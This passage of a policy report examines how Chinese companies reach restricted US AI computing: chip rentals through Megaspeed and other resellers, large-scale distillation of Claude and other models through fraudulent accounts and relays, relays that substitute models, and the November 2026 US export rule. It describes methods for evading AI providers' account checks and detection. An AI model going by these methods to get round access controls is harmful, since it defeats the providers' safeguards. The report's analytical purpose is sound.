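The ban did not stop deliveries either. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025, worth about $787 million, or about $44,850 each. The Aivres order for 249 systems is dated July 2025, a month after the ban. If each system is a rack of 72 chips, like those in Jakarta, the order comes to 17,928 chips for $804 million, also about $44,850 each. Reuters could not confirm that Aivres delivered the order, but the quantities and prices match so closely that most of it very probably arrived.

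Nvidia maintains that it banned all sales and shipments in June 2025, and that the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send parts and replacement components. That exception seems unlikely to account for 17,544 chips. When Reuters published the internal records, Nvidia answered that its "policy is to comply" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*).

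Megaspeed's defence relies on inspections. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a December 2025 statement in which the company said that US officials, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites within six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers. If accurate, this is evidence against the smuggling allegation at the sites they visited. It has no bearing on remote use, because counting servers in a Malaysian data centre doesn't reveal whether someone in Hangzhou is using them.

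Bloomberg's later report *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes two Chinese firms that installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Huang. Their presence there would not by itself prove that Megaspeed supplied them. In early 2026, Indonesian police acting at US request reportedly raided Megaspeed's local unit and found unused racks and no Nvidia chips. Reuters' records list an Indonesian project for 625 systems. The empty racks could equally mean that someone moved the chips elsewhere or that the deal fell through.

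### What the authorities and landlords did

In November 2026 the US government added Megaspeed, Apex, Speedmatrix and four other companies to the Entity List. The stated reason, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, was a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips. The rule contains no finding that a diversion took place. Alibaba replied that Apex had never diverted chips subject to US restrictions and that it would pursue all legal avenues. A company can truthfully deny diverting chips while renting thousands of them.

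The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, but no charges had been reported by late November 2026. The department has brought charges over alleged hardware shipments. In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it announced the indictment of three people for allegedly conspiring to send American-assembled AI servers to China.

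Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its police are investigating Megaspeed under domestic law. China Money Network reports that the investigation concerns corporate fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers. A reseller that lied to a server builder about its customers could therefore face prosecution in Singapore even if renting out the chips was lawful there.

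Data center landlords acted before any court did. Bridge Data Centres removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian buildings in February 2026, and US banks that had lent to Bridge's Malaysian facility tightened their loan documents (ChinaTechNews, *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*, 2026). Another landlord, DayOne, began telling its lenders on November 24, right after the US blacklisting, that it would end its contracts with Speedmatrix, which rented 18 megawatts from it. DayOne had an unusually strong motive because it hoped to sell shares in the United States. Malaysia's government also advised all the country's data center operators not to host or serve the seven blacklisted companies (Faisal, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*, 2026).

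### How the cases became public

Each kind of record showed a different part of a chain. Tenders name the end user but may omit the provider, and only public bodies have to post them. Company filings revealed the pledge to Apex, which is evidence of a financial relationship but doesn't show who used the servers. Trade records gave the number, value and date of a shipment and named the importer, which may have been acting for someone else. Megaspeed's internal records came closest to naming its customers, but they include deals that may never have happened. No assignment log has been published, so the servers' use can't be traced publicly beyond the company that signed the contract.

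In both of the large cases, the customer was in place before the machines were. Aivres had INF Tech lined up before Indosat bought its racks, and Apex's deposits were large enough to pay for hardware. A server builder or lender is therefore in a good position to ask who the main customer is, because it can still withhold the chips or the loan. The cloud company's landlord usually learns less about the customer and learns it later.

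These cases don't show how common concealment is, because nobody knows how many rentals there are and reporters find cases where documents happen to exist. The Megaspeed records came out during a scandal that began when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair, reportedly with Alice Huang. A similar company without such a connection might have attracted much less attention. Rentals inside the United States are even harder to find. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably use them but prefer other countries, where the US government has less power to gather intelligence. US rentals may also be less visible because chips that never leave the country don't appear in foreign customs records.

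The law has also distorted the sample. Until November 2026, most Chinese companies had little legal reason to hide when they rented chips abroad, and INF Tech could sign in its own name. Now its provider might need a license, which would give INF Tech a motive to find someone else to sign. Past cases therefore probably involve less concealment than future ones will.

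## Cases involving resold access to AI models

Reporters can find tenders, company filings and customs records when someone rents thousands of chips, but when someone buys a model's answers through a relay, few records exist outside the relay and the provider. Much of the public evidence therefore comes from one provider, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports the export controls that restrict them, and it has not published the logs behind its findings.

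Most of these cases involve distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. AI labs routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but the leading labs forbid customers from using distillation to build competing models.

### Anthropic's findings of February 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese laboratories. An exchange is one request and its answer. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. The traffic came through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 700 exchanges each. One programmer with an AI assistant could send that many, so if the relays spread the traffic evenly, few accounts would have stood out by volume.

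The laboratories bought their access from commercial relays. One relay network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. It spread its accounts across Anthropic's own API and third-party cloud platforms, and when Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it. No account in such a network belongs to a single end user, so Anthropic could not tell from an account's details which laboratory had sent a request.

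Anthropic named the laboratories by combining network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The evidence differed for each laboratory:

| Laboratory | What Anthropic relied on |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Identical traffic patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods across accounts, and metadata that led to specific researchers |
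| Moonshot | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Metadata and infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

The metadata is the most persuasive evidence because it points to particular people, but Anthropic has not published it, so outsiders cannot check it. Coordinated timing and shared payments show that accounts have a common operator, but that operator could be the relay. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. This timing is suggestive evidence against MiniMax, but many heavy users switch quickly to a better model.

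The metadata also came from the end users' side of the relay. Anthropic could trace these requests to people only because the relay didn't remove identifying details, and a provider can't count on that with every relay.

### Larger campaigns by the summer

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and gives totals for five of them. The totals cover different periods, so the table also gives a daily average, counting May to July as 92 days.

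| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | 20,000 |

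DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July was about 80 times what Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Better detection may explain some of that growth.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the US policy institute SCSP, includes a figure for Alibaba that Anthropic published in June of 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. That period overlaps with the one in the September report, so adding this figure to the earlier ones could count some exchanges twice. SCSP cautions that all such counts are allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified.

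Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged about 850 exchanges that day, more than the average account in the February case sent in total. Anthropic closed one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved to another. Some accounts in the second group also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a provider that attributed all of such an account's traffic to Alibaba would have been partly wrong.

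In a smaller case of the same problem, Anthropic was investigating biological research when it found a single account that had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. The account relayed messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them had spent about an hour drafting a grant application for virus research at a state-associated laboratory. The application revealed which laboratory it was, but not who the other customers were.

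Anthropic gave no totals for MiniMax and SenseTime, whose methods were different. It found that MiniMax had set up its own relay through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. The relay sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic concluded that MiniMax built the relay to collect other people's exchanges for training. That is plausible because a company that only wanted to sell model access would probably offer its own models too. But Anthropic did not explain how it connected the shell company to MiniMax.

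SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations with Claude. A complete customer list from the intermediary would not lead an investigator to SenseTime, because it would name only the people who sent the requests. SenseTime acquired the transcripts later, in a sale that did not appear in Anthropic's records. To find a buyer like this, an investigator needs to know what the reseller does with its logs as well as who its customers are.

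### Services that passed their users' requests to Claude

Some of the laboratories also used Claude inside their own products. Anthropic reports that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, forwarded customers' requests to Claude without telling them and displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It saved at least some of the exchanges to train its models. Anthropic can't say what share of Kimi's answers came from Claude, because it sees only the requests that reached Claude.

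DeepSeek did something similar, but more selectively. It tagged users who reached its models through other companies' coding tools and relayed some of their requests to Claude. Xiaomi saved conversations between its own models and their users, then ran them through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi showed Claude's answers to its users, so those users received answers from the model they had asked for, but their conversations still went to another company.

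These users had not tried to get around Anthropic's restrictions, and most would have had no way to know they were using Claude. Some would have had good reason to avoid an American company. One Kimi user, who Anthropic judges is probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of footage of one person from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu. A DeepSeek user was working with data from a Russian defence ministry agency, and the forwarded requests contained working passwords for a government database.

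Conversations like these gave Anthropic unusually good clues about who wrote them. But Anthropic still had to infer the military affiliation from the text, and presents it only as likely.

Embedding can also make the end users look more acceptable than the company serving them. A Chinese app studio used Claude, through Chinese relays, to run invented characters on more than 20 dating apps aimed at Americans. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these characters talking to at least 25,000 people, who had been promised real human company. An investigator who looked only at the people chatting would have found Americans, whom Anthropic is free to serve. Anthropic's regional policy excluded the studio, which sat between the relays and those users.

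For an auditor, a product's label is poor evidence of which model it uses. A company that buys only products labeled as using Chinese models may still be sending its data to an American provider. A list of a reseller's direct customers may include a software firm without showing what the firm does with its access.

### The US agencies' advisory

The US government has made its own accusations. In July 2026, President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale, as Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale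 Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, starting no later than late 2024. The accusation therefore does not depend only on what Anthropic saw. Anthropic's September report covers the same companies except StepFun, and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime.

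The advisory lists four routes to the models:

- the laboratories' own APIs
- cloud companies
- aggregators, which offer many models through one connection and automatically obscure details about the user
- relays, known in China as "transfer stations"

The companies also saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

Laboratories sell access through cloud companies and some aggregators, so the list implies that some of the traffic passed through businesses with proper contracts. But the agencies do not name those businesses or estimate how much traffic took each route.

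The advisory leaves other important points unproven. The agencies write that the Chinese government "likely" knew of the campaigns, which is not a claim that it ordered them. The section on attribution lists which models each company distilled, and roughly when, but does not explain how the agencies know, so readers cannot assess the evidence. The agencies may have good reasons to protect their sources.

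At least one passage in the advisory is wrong as written. The agencies state that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, and the agencies themselves date R1 to early 2025. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The error doesn't undermine the general accusation, which Anthropic's more detailed findings support, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory alone to determine which models were used to train which.

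The agencies also describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. Counts of exchanges cannot establish that, because they don't measure how much the resulting models improved. SCSP, which favours a firm response, acknowledges real engineering progress in China and notes that test scores cannot distinguish this progress from gains due to distillation.

The accused companies have said little in public about the distillation claims. None of the three laboratories named in February had responded when the trade site TechInformed published its report. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one of several factors in those companies' progress. The officials' description is accurate,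 and Anthropic and the US agencies accept it, but it does not address the complaint from Anthropic and the agencies that the companies lacked permission and hid who they were.

### The relay market

Relays have many customers besides a handful of laboratories. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants spend their days selling access to Claude and ChatGPT. Such sellers take payment in yuan. They hide from the American provider but advertise openly, so customers and investigators can easily find them through their advertisements.

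The largest count comes from the security company Team Cymru, whose researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of internet scanning data, and later more than 80,000 (Markovic 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China*). All but 58 of the first group ran one of two related programs that anyone can download. The relays were on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them, so no single host could shut down most of the market.

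The figure of 80,000 is a count of servers, and one seller may run many. Some of the servers may not sell anything. Cimpanu (2026), in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*, notes that companies typically use this kind of gateway to store repeated answers and reduce their bills. But a scan that recognises relays mainly by common software would also miss those built in some other way. The figure is best read as evidence of a large market, not as a count of resellers with barred customers.

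Team Cymru also measured traffic, which is stronger evidence of who was using the relays. More than 4,000 network addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays on US servers. Over eight days in late August, those addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7. Anthropic's regional policy excludes users in China, regardless of who employs them.

Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading 81 gigabytes and downloading 1.4 gigabytes. Markovic reports that this could fit large-scale automated use, but Team Cymru could not read the requests, so it could not confirm distillation. The imbalance is weak evidence of distillation because a distiller wants the model's answers, which are in the downloaded data. A coding assistant that resends a long conversation and several files with every question would also upload far more than it downloads.

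Academic papers provide one of the few measures of how common relays are among a group of users. Zhang and colleagues searched the published code of papers from two AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects that used a language model through an API. Of these, 21 used at least one shadow API, an undocumented relay that serves excluded regions. The team then traced those services to other projects and found 187 papers that used them. Most of the authors worked at institutions in places such as China, where providers restrict access. These researchers had ordinary purposes and named the relay in their published code.

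Resellers' prices vary widely. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) tracked 49 relays and found that the ten cheapest typically charged 94% to 98% below the official price. One package offered $3,333 worth of Anthropic's service for 425 yuan, or about $60. But Wu and colleagues found that other relays charge the official price or more, so a seller with normal prices may still be unauthorised.

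A very low price is more informative, because a reseller paying the official rate could not stay in business charging 3% of it. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* summarises an investigation by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who attributes the discounts to stolen credentials, substituted models and the sale of users' data. Shared subscriptions, which the US agencies mention, are another possible explanation. An investigator cannot tell from the price alone which of these applies.

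### What relay customers receive

Relays also deceive their customers. Zhang and colleagues, mostly at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, closely tested three of the 17 shadow APIs they identified. They sent the same questions to each relay and to the official service, using eight models.

The largest gap was on questions from the US medical licensing examination, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% correctly through Google's API and an average of 37% through the relays. All three relays did about equally badly. On a test of legal reasoning, the same model scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the relays. Other results were much closer, and on mathematics and science questions one relay averaged less than three points below the official services.

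Settings or technical faults could also lower a relay's score, so a low score doesn't prove that the relay used a different model. The team therefore used a program that asks a service a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. In 11 of the 24 combinations of relay and model, the closest match was not the model the relay claimed to offer. For example, two relays advertised GPT-5 but gave answers that most resembled those of a small, freely downloadable Chinese model.

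Zhang and colleagues checked the method on six services they had set up themselves, three honest and three dishonest. It was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged an honest service in 3% of tests, so error alone is unlikely to explain 11 mismatches out of 24. In four of the mismatches, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same company. This suggests careless routing, or that the method has trouble distinguishing closely related models, rather than an attempt to save money.

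The program identified the model behind all three relays as Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model they advertised, so it did not detect substitution in the medical test. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why the model's scores collapsed. Three independent operators would be unlikely to fail so similarly by chance, so the relays may have shared a supplier that altered the requests or cut the answers short. The evidence that relays substitute models is good, but it comes from other models, such as GPT-5.

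When a relay substitutes another model for the one it sold, its end users are harder to trace. A customer may sincerely tell an auditor that it used GPT-5, and show invoices for it, without ever having reached OpenAI. The relay's sales records would then overstate how much excluded users used the provider's service. An investigator has to match those records against the provider's logs quickly, because four of the 17 services had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished their paper.

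### Fraudulent accounts and authorised resellers

Nearly all the evidence in these cases concerns accounts that someone opened under a false identity or stole. An authorised reseller, by contrast, has signed a contract in its own name and pays its bills, but it might not disclose its customers. The provider then knows who holds the account but may still be serving someone it excludes.

Anthropic has published counts of fraudulent accounts for several laboratories, the US agencies describe the use of such accounts across four families of models, and Team Cymru independently found the relays by scanning the internet. These sources may be wrong about particular companies or totals, but they leave little doubt that relays operate on a large scale and that Chinese laboratories have used them.

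Stolen credentials can make a fraudulent user look like a legitimate customer. Anthropic reports that relays often use API keys belonging to real companies. In a separate case, criminals stole a company's key from one of its software suppliers and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An auditor who traces suspicious traffic to a company should therefore consider whether its key was stolen before concluding that it resold its access.

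There is far less evidence about authorised resellers. The closest documented case is Sichuan University's tender for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, but the tender does not show whether the Chinese intermediary was allowed to resell the service or whether Microsoft knew about the university. Some of the intermediaries whose transcripts SenseTime bought may have been businesses with proper accounts, but Anthropic does not name them. The US agencies mention cloud companies and aggregators only as general categories of business. None of these sources identifies an authorised reseller that knowingly hid an excluded customer from an AI laboratory.

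Barred users may reach AI models through honest-looking resellers more often than the public cases suggest. Laboratories look for false identities, shared payment details and sudden bursts of traffic, but an honest-looking reseller has a genuine identity and a good reason to send large volumes of mixed requests. If its contract does not require it to name its customers, it breaks no rule by not naming them, and nobody has a reason to investigate. A laboratory that finds a barred user behind a valued partner can settle the matter privately, but it has a strong reason to publicise an attack by a competitor.

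## What US law requires a provider to find out, and the dispute over it

Until November 2026, US export law gave a cloud company little reason to ask who a reseller's customers were. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that renting out a computer is not an export. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 keeps part of that position but restricts large rentals based on who ultimately owns the company that uses the chips.

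### Why renting out computers was not an export

In October 2008, BIS received a letter asking how the export rules applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) answered in an advisory opinion that the rules do not cover supplying computing capacity, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. A provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, and it did not become an exporter when a foreign user downloaded the results.

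The opinion left some duties in place. A provider that sends controlled software or unpublished technical manuals to a customer is still exporting them. A US provider also needs a license for any service that it knows will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. But a provider that did not know what its customer was doing had no general duty to ask.

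BIS warned that different facts could lead to different obligations, and most AI rentals differ from the service it considered in 2008. The letter described a service in which work moved among many machines, so nobody could tell which user was on which machine. BIS accepted this as a reason not to apply a rule that barred nationals of five countries from using certain exported computers. That reason would be much weaker for rented AI chips, because an assignment log normally records which customer had which chip.

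BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to software that customers use online without downloading it. The user sends data to a server in the United States, where the software processes it and returns the results. BIS found that this was not an export of software, even when the user was a foreign government. Access to an AI model works in much the same way, since the customer never receives a copy of the model.

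### What the November 2026 rule covers

BIS's new rule, section 744.24 of the export regulations, controls the chips themselves. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a license if they have "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data center that will supply significant computing power to certain companies. BIS did not declare that renting out chips is now an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule considerably narrows the earlier position without entirely overturning it.

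The restricted companies are those headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. Johnson wrongly describes the rule as applying to data centers in those countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies it to data centers "wherever located", based on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

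Apex, the Singapore company that appears in Megaspeed's records, would therefore count as a restricted customer because Alibaba owns it. A German company would not count as one just because it employs a Chinese engineer.

The rule covers direct and indirect access. If a Malaysian data center rents chips to a Japanese reseller, and the reseller rents them to a company in Hangzhou, the data center supplies the Hangzhou company indirectly, even though the reseller is Japanese.

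US export rules often disregard a small share of American content in a foreign product, but Morrison Foerster explains that this allowance does not apply to covered American chips. A server that a foreign company builds around one is still subject to US export controls.

The license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which product or video to show a user, because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. This exemption is hard for providers to apply because it depends on what the customer runs, which they do not normally inspect. A customer could also switch from recommending videos to training a language model on the same chips within a month.

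BIS will judge license applications case by case, so the license requirement is not a ban. The same rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). For other companies, BIS can ask about the intended customers before the chips arrive.

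The rule may still change. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented, and is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

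### What counts as knowledge

The definition of knowledge in export law that BIS quoted in 2009 includes "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will arise. An operator can therefore have knowledge, in the legal sense, of a Chinese end user without having seen that company's contract.

Suppose a Singapore reseller with four employees orders 1,000 chips. A company in Hangzhou pays the deposit, and the reseller refuses to name its customer. The operator would find it hard to argue that it was unaware of a high probability that the customer was in China, and avoiding further questions would not help its case. If the reseller had named a plausible customer and produced ownership records that checked out, the operator would probably lack knowledge, even if the reseller had lied.

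The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires data centers, foreign chip foundries and chip exporters to conduct "robust due diligence" on their customers. These companies must check for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the restricted countries. This check is broader than the license test. A Chinese investor that owns 30% of a Singapore startup is not necessarily its ultimate parent, but a proper check should still find the investor.

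A provider's customer, in the ordinary sense, is the reseller. A provider that checks only the reseller's owners might believe it has done its due diligence without knowing whether a restricted company has indirect access. The rule therefore gives providers a strong reason to identify the reseller's customers too, a practice called look-through. BIS's summary of the duty does not specify which documents are sufficient or how many resellers down the chain a provider must check.

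### Working out the threshold

The rule applies only above a threshold of 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It therefore takes 759 H100s to exceed the threshold.

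Now take three resellers that rent H100s in one data center. Each supplies 300 chips to a different company, and all three companies belong to one parent in China:

| Reseller | End user | Chips | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Subsidiary in Singapore | 300 | 4.7 million |
| B | Subsidiary in Dubai | 300 | 4.7 million |
| C | Subsidiary in Tokyo | 300 | 4.7 million |
| All three | One parent in China | 900 | 14.2 million |

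Each reseller can truthfully report that its customer uses well under half the threshold. None sees what the other two supply. The data center operator can see all 900 chips, but its records list them under three resellers with no apparent connection to China.

The operator can apply the rule only if it knows the customers behind all three. If it identifies only two, it counts 9.5 million TPP and concludes that no license is needed. Even knowing the names of all three subsidiaries may not be enough, because they may not resemble each other or the parent's name. The operator has to find out who owns each subsidiary and then add up the chips.

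The example would be harder if the subsidiaries had three different Chinese parents. BIS describes the control as covering computing for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Three unrelated users with 300 chips each would fall below the limit if it applies to each company, but would exceed it if it applies to all restricted customers together. Morrison Foerster uses the plural when describing the threshold and suggests that operators consider separating these customers' computing from everyone else's, which fits the combined reading. The firm also lists how computing is added up as a key issue for public comments. Until BIS clarifies the point, the cautious approach is to count all restricted customers' computing together.

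Fewer chips are enough to exceed the threshold if they are newer models. By Nvidia's specifications, a B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them exceed it. In the earlier example, the customer that took 605 of a reseller's 800 chips would be below the threshold with H100s and far above it with B200s. An auditor therefore needs to know which model the chips are as well as how many there are.

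The auditor needs to know how many chips each customer had at once, because TPP measures the computing power a customer has at one time. A bill in chip-hours does not show this, since 576,000 chip-hours could mean 800 chips for 30 days or 8,000 chips for three days.

Morrison Foerster explains that the limit also applies to the combined chips in "linked data centers", meaning sites on a network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator that supplies restricted companies with 400 H100s at each of two linked sites is at 12.7 million TPP, which is over the limit. If the sites run separately, each is at 6.3 million, which is under it. The operator should know how its own sites are connected, but a company that rents from several unrelated operators could stay below the limit at each one.

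### When the answer changes

A provider has to keep checking after signup, because the rule also covers later changes in use. Suppose an operator imported its chips to serve a Japanese games company. When that contract ends, a reseller uses the same chips to serve a company in Shenzhen. The chips have not moved, but the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer now needs a license if the computing exceeds the threshold. This applies even to an operator that bought the chips second-hand and took no part in the original export.

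Growth can have the same effect, since a restricted customer that expands from 700 H100s to 800 crosses the limit. A takeover probably can too, if a Chinese group buys a previously independent end user. Providers can detect growth from their own records if they know which chips the customer uses, but they can learn about a takeover only by checking ownership again.

Data centers already supplying restricted companies above the limit have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. BIS says that those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a data center that expects to buy another generation of chips.

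BIS's summaries of these duties for existing services and later changes do not repeat the word "knowledge". The general test probably still applies, but an operator would be unwise to rely on its ignorance of a reseller's customers. Older rentals also carry some legal risk, because the rule makes what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments. The day after the announcement, Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia was warning customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

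### Whether the rule reaches resellers and model access

BIS's summary and explanation of the rule do not name resellers, but the rule's words "direct or indirect" cover their business. Some resellers are also clearly subject to the rule themselves. A company that rents floor space but owns the servers, as Megaspeed did, owns the chips and may need a license if it takes on a restricted customer.

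The law is less clear for a reseller that rents chips from a cloud company and sublets them. The reseller neither owns the chips nor runs the data center. But BIS's list of those who may need a license includes any "other party making the transfer", which might cover a reseller that assigns chips to a new end user. The cloud company cannot safely assume that the reseller bears all the responsibility.

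BIS does not explicitly mention model access either. The rule could be read broadly, starting from BIS's stated aim of preventing American chips from being used to train or run advanced models that could support military work. The rule covers computing supplied "to or for" restricted companies, and a laboratory that runs its model to answer a Chinese company's requests is, in a sense, using chips for that company.

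The narrower reading is more convincing. The rule concerns access to computing power, and a customer who sends requests to a finished model doesn't decide what the chips do. The 2014 opinion on software used online also suggests that such access isn't an export. The threshold is difficult to apply because a laboratory's chips usually serve many customers at once, so no fixed number of them belongs to any one customer. The same rule also deletes a January 2025 control that BIS had never enforced, which covered exports of AI model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

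Ordinary model access, including most of the distillation traffic that Anthropic describes, is therefore probably still left to the laboratory's own terms. The exception would be a laboratory or cloud company that reserves hundreds of chips to run a model for one customer, because that is much closer in substance to renting out the chips.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Because the rule works by controlling exported chips, it has limited effect on data centers inside the United States. Tan points out that selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. A Chinese company that can no longer rent computing in Malaysia may therefore try to rent it in Virginia, and Tan warned in May 2026 that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage this.

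The Remote Access Security Act would close that gap by letting BIS control remote access. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, introduced the current version in April 2025, according to congress.wiki's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House passed the new one on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

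The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. Two Republican and two Democratic senators back the Senate's own version, S. 3519, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate and the president would still have to approve the Act.

Supporters of tighter chip controls have seen the annual defense bill as a quicker way to pass them. In early December, the committee's chair, Tim Scott, endorsed adding a group of chip bills to it, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), the House then put those three chip bills into its text, but not the Remote Access Security Act.

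If passed, the Act would give BIS the authority to regulate remote access, but it would not oblige providers to identify anyone until BIS wrote regulations requiring it. Tan expects the regulations to require cloud companies to verify that both their buyers and the end users are unrestricted or have a license, with civil and criminal penalties for companies in the United States and abroad. That would be a clearer duty to look past the buyer to the end user than the one in the November rule.

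The table compares the two measures for a company with its headquarters in China.

| What the company does | Under the November 2026 rule | If the Act passes |
|---|---|---|
| Rents 900 H100s in Malaysia | The supplier needs a license | BIS could regulate the rental directly |
| Rents 300 H100s in Malaysia | No license, unless other restricted use brings the total over the threshold | BIS could set a lower threshold |
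| Rents 900 H100s in the United States | Probably no license, because nobody exports the chips | BIS could require a license |
| Sends requests to an American AI model | Probably no license | Depends on how BIS defines remote access |

IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a policy institute that supports the Act, argues that the Senate version, S. 3519, defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly, and it recommends a broader definition. A narrow definition would give resellers a reason to describe their service as something else.

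### Whether chip controls work without rental controls

Supporters of controls on renting argue that banning chip sales to certain companies achieves little if those companies can still use the chips over the internet. Lawler has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls. Tan adds that the Pentagon uses the same kinds of chips for work on automated targeting, so the military value of the computing does not depend on who owns the hardware.

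Opponents reply that individual rentals, such as INF Tech's, are often too small to matter much. Supporters can answer that rentals add up and that some, such as Tencent's, are much larger. The models that Alibaba and ByteDance appear to have trained on rented chips are better evidence than any single contract that rentals matter.

The supporters have the stronger argument about large rentals. But the threshold is low for a measure aimed at leading models. The training run that Heim and Egan estimated at 60 days on 48,000 H100s would take more than ten years on 758 of them.

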